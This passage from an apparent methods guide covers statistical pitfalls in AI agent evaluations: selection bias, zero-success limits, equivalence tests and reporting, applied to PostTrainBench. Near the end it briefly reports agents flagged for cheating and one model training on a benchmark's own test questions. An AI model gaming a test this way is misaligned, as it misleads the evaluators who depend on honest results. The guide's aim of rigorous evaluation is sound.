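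To estimate the inflation, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew a smaller sample of tasks with replacement, such as 268 from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and ranked all the systems again. Each time, they measured how far the new winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then averaged these gaps and scaled the average down to account for the full benchmark's larger number of tasks. When they tested the correction by choosing winners on half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half, it reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

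This method resamples tasks, so it suits claims that extend beyond the tasks tested. It isn't meant for claims about a fixed set of tasks, where the inflation comes only from run variance. Xu and colleagues also warn that it can overcorrect when the true differences between systems are about as large as the noise.

### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner with one set of runs and report its score from another. In the running example, testing six models once on 25 randomly chosen tasks uses 150 runs, which leaves 30 to run the winner once on each of the 30 tasks. As an estimate of the winner's score on these 30 tasks, the average of the new runs has no selection bias and a standard error of 0.037. If the report also gives the winner's lead over the runner-up, the runner-up needs new runs too.

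Fresh runs on the same tasks are not quite enough to support a claim about performance beyond those tasks. If six models are equally good across all tasks and each attempts the same 30 tasks once, the winner's score is about 0.052 too high relative to the others. New runs on those tasks would remove about 0.041 of this excess, and only new tasks would remove the rest.

If the budget doesn't allow fresh runs, the evaluator can instead shrink the scores towards the average. In the earlier reliability example, six models attempted 30 tasks in one scaffold, and the reliability for claims about the models was 0.60. A leader that scored 0.15 above the average of the six would have an expected true advantage of 0.60 × 0.15, or 0.09. This correction is rough because six models are too few to estimate the reliability precisely.

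Evaluators also select winners when they try several prompts or scaffolds and report the best. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction for this called SIREN, which has four steps:

1. Finish the search and fix a shortlist of candidates.
2. Split a separate set of test items in half at random. Use the scores on one half to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for better scores.
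3. Use the other half to calculate the weighted average score of the shortlist.
4. Repeat the split, ten times in their experiments, and average the results.

A bootstrap that randomly reweights the test items then gives an interval, which includes the uncertainty about which candidate is best.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on prompts for 11 language models answering mathematics and law questions. The winner's own score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, while SIREN's result was within 0.2 points of it.

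However, the reference value uses the same weighting as SIREN, which favours SIREN in this comparison. The default setting also makes the weights almost equal. For example, two prompts that score 35% and 30% get weights of 51% and 49%. The result is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, although a developer would normally deploy only the best prompt. An evaluator who wants to know how well the chosen prompt works should choose it on one half of the items and score it on the other. With only 30 research tasks, this leaves little data for each step, so fresh runs are again the safer choice.

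### What zero successes rule out

At a success rate of p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate still compatible with n failures at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 63% for three failures, 26% for ten and 9.5% for 30. With at least 30 runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation.

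The limit also depends on how the runs are spread over tasks. Suppose a system always solves one task in five and never solves the others. Ten runs on one randomly chosen task would all fail 80% of the time, while ten runs on ten different randomly chosen tasks would all fail only 11% of the time, so spreading the runs is much more likely to reveal the capability.

If one model fails all 180 runs in the running case, with six runs on each of the 30 tasks, the limits are:

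| Claim | Highest success rate still possible |
|---|---|
| One task named in advance | 39% |
| Average over these 30 tasks | 1.7% |
| Average over similar tasks | 9.5% |

The last limit is much higher than the second because 30 tasks could easily miss a small group of tasks that the system always solves. The first limit is high because only six runs test any one task directly, which matters if that task is the dangerous one.

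All these limits apply only to the scaffold, time limit and prompts that the evaluator used. If the question is whether the system could succeed, a run in which it refused to try doesn't count as a failure, just as a crashed run doesn't.

### No difference found, or a small difference shown

Comparisons can be inconclusive in the same way. "No difference found" means that the interval around the lead includes zero. To show that a difference is small, the evaluator must choose the smallest difference that matters, called the margin of equivalence, before seeing the results. The whole interval must then lie within that margin on both sides of zero. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% error rate here because the evaluator runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction.

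Suppose A leads B by 0.01 on the 30 tasks after all 180 runs. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.05 to 0.07, which includes zero, so the evaluator hasn't detected a difference. If differences below 0.05 don't matter, the evaluator also hasn't shown that the models are close enough to treat as equal, because the 90% interval, −0.039 to 0.059, extends past 0.05.

Showing that the models perform about equally usually takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of showing this when the models are equal, the evaluator would need about 275 runs of each model, or 1,100 GPU-days, which is three times the budget. For a claim about tasks beyond these 30, the chance would be at most 23% even with unlimited repeats, because 30 tasks leave too much uncertainty. With budgets of this size, most null results are therefore evidence only against large differences.

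Some decisions depend on only one limit of the interval. For example, showing that a system scores below a safety threshold requires the upper limit, not just the average, to be below the threshold.

### What a report should state

Medicine has a reporting checklist for trials that change course or stop because of their results. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* (Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues, 2020) recommends reporting when the researchers planned to check the results and when they did, whether the stopping rules were binding, how they estimated the effect, and the interim results behind each decision. If the researchers changed the plan, they should report whether they had already seen results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for medical trials in general, also recommends reporting who decided to stop the trial.

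Readers need this information because the number of planned checks can determine whether a lead counts as a finding. Liu and Garrison discuss a review of 143 trials that were stopped early. Of these, 28 did not use a stricter threshold at the early check, and reports of another 28 omitted the monitoring method or the threshold.

Reports also need to state how unfinished runs are handled. On Accelerate Bench, the model provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs. Liu and colleagues counted these as failures, which gave a total score of 59.4%, but also reported the model's 65.6% average on the other 29 tasks. When an infrastructure fault stopped a run, they replaced it with a run fixed in advance, so they couldn't pick a lucky one. Kampa and colleagues report how many of each agent's five runs succeeded, and list best-run scores separately from averages so that readers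 don't confuse the two.

A report that lists only the resolved comparisons can make a small evaluation look more decisive than it was. Huang points out that a decision rule can keep its error rate low by deciding only the easy comparisons, so a report should also include the number left unresolved.

### Applying the list to PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours on one GPU to train a small language model for a given test. It is a useful example because its design is fairly typical. The table applies the list to Rank and colleagues' results.

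| Item | What a report should state | PostTrainBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which tasks it covers, whether it concerns models or systems, and the smallest difference that matters | How well agents train small models within ten hours; no stated population of tasks or smallest difference |
| Division of runs | Tasks, repeats and systems, including versions tried and dropped | 28 tasks; three runs per task for ten systems and one for 12 |
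| Variances | Run variance, between-task variance and how the evaluator estimated them | Standard deviation of the total score for the ten repeated systems |
| Task selection | How the evaluator chose, grouped and weighted the tasks | Every combination of four small models and seven tests; weights listed |
| Stopping rule | What could end the evaluation early, and who decided | No early stopping described; cost limited the repeats |
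| Checks | Planned and actual number, and who saw the results | None described |
| Unfinished or invalid runs | How many, why, and what score they received | Runs flagged for cheating get the untrained model's score |
| Unresolved comparisons | Which pairs the data can't separate | All 22 systems ranked, with no ties marked for overlapping results |

The standard deviations range from 0.8 to 4.5 points, but each comes from only three passes. Averaging the ten variances and taking the square root gives a more stable estimate of about 2.5 points. If the systems are about equally noisy, the 95% margin for the difference between two systems on these 28 tasks is 4.3 points when both have three runs per task, 6.1 when one has three and the other has one, and 7.5 when both have one.

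Some differences are large enough for this design to support. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2%. Both differences are well outside the margin of 6.1 points.

The results do not show which system is best. The top five scored between 19.7% and 23.2%, too close to separate any of the other four from the leader, Claude Opus 4.6. If the five were equally good, the leader's score would be about 1.7 points too high on average. Rank and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.5's scores in two scaffolds, 17.1% and 17.3%, as effectively equivalent. The comparison found no difference, but with a margin of 6.1 points, the true scores could be several points apart.

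Wider claims are weaker still, because the 28 tasks reuse the same four models and seven tests and are all about one kind of research. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro, in second place, by 1.6 points, but the two would be level without GPQA, the test of science questions.

The benchmark can also show that an agent is capable of a particular result, if someone verifies the run. Rank and colleagues highlight a run in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a model to 89% on a function-calling test, compared with 67% for the developer's own version. This run was far from typical, since the agent averaged 30.8% on that test. The agent trained on the test's own questions in some of its runs, so a reader would need to know that it didn't do so in this one before treating 89% as evidence of skill.
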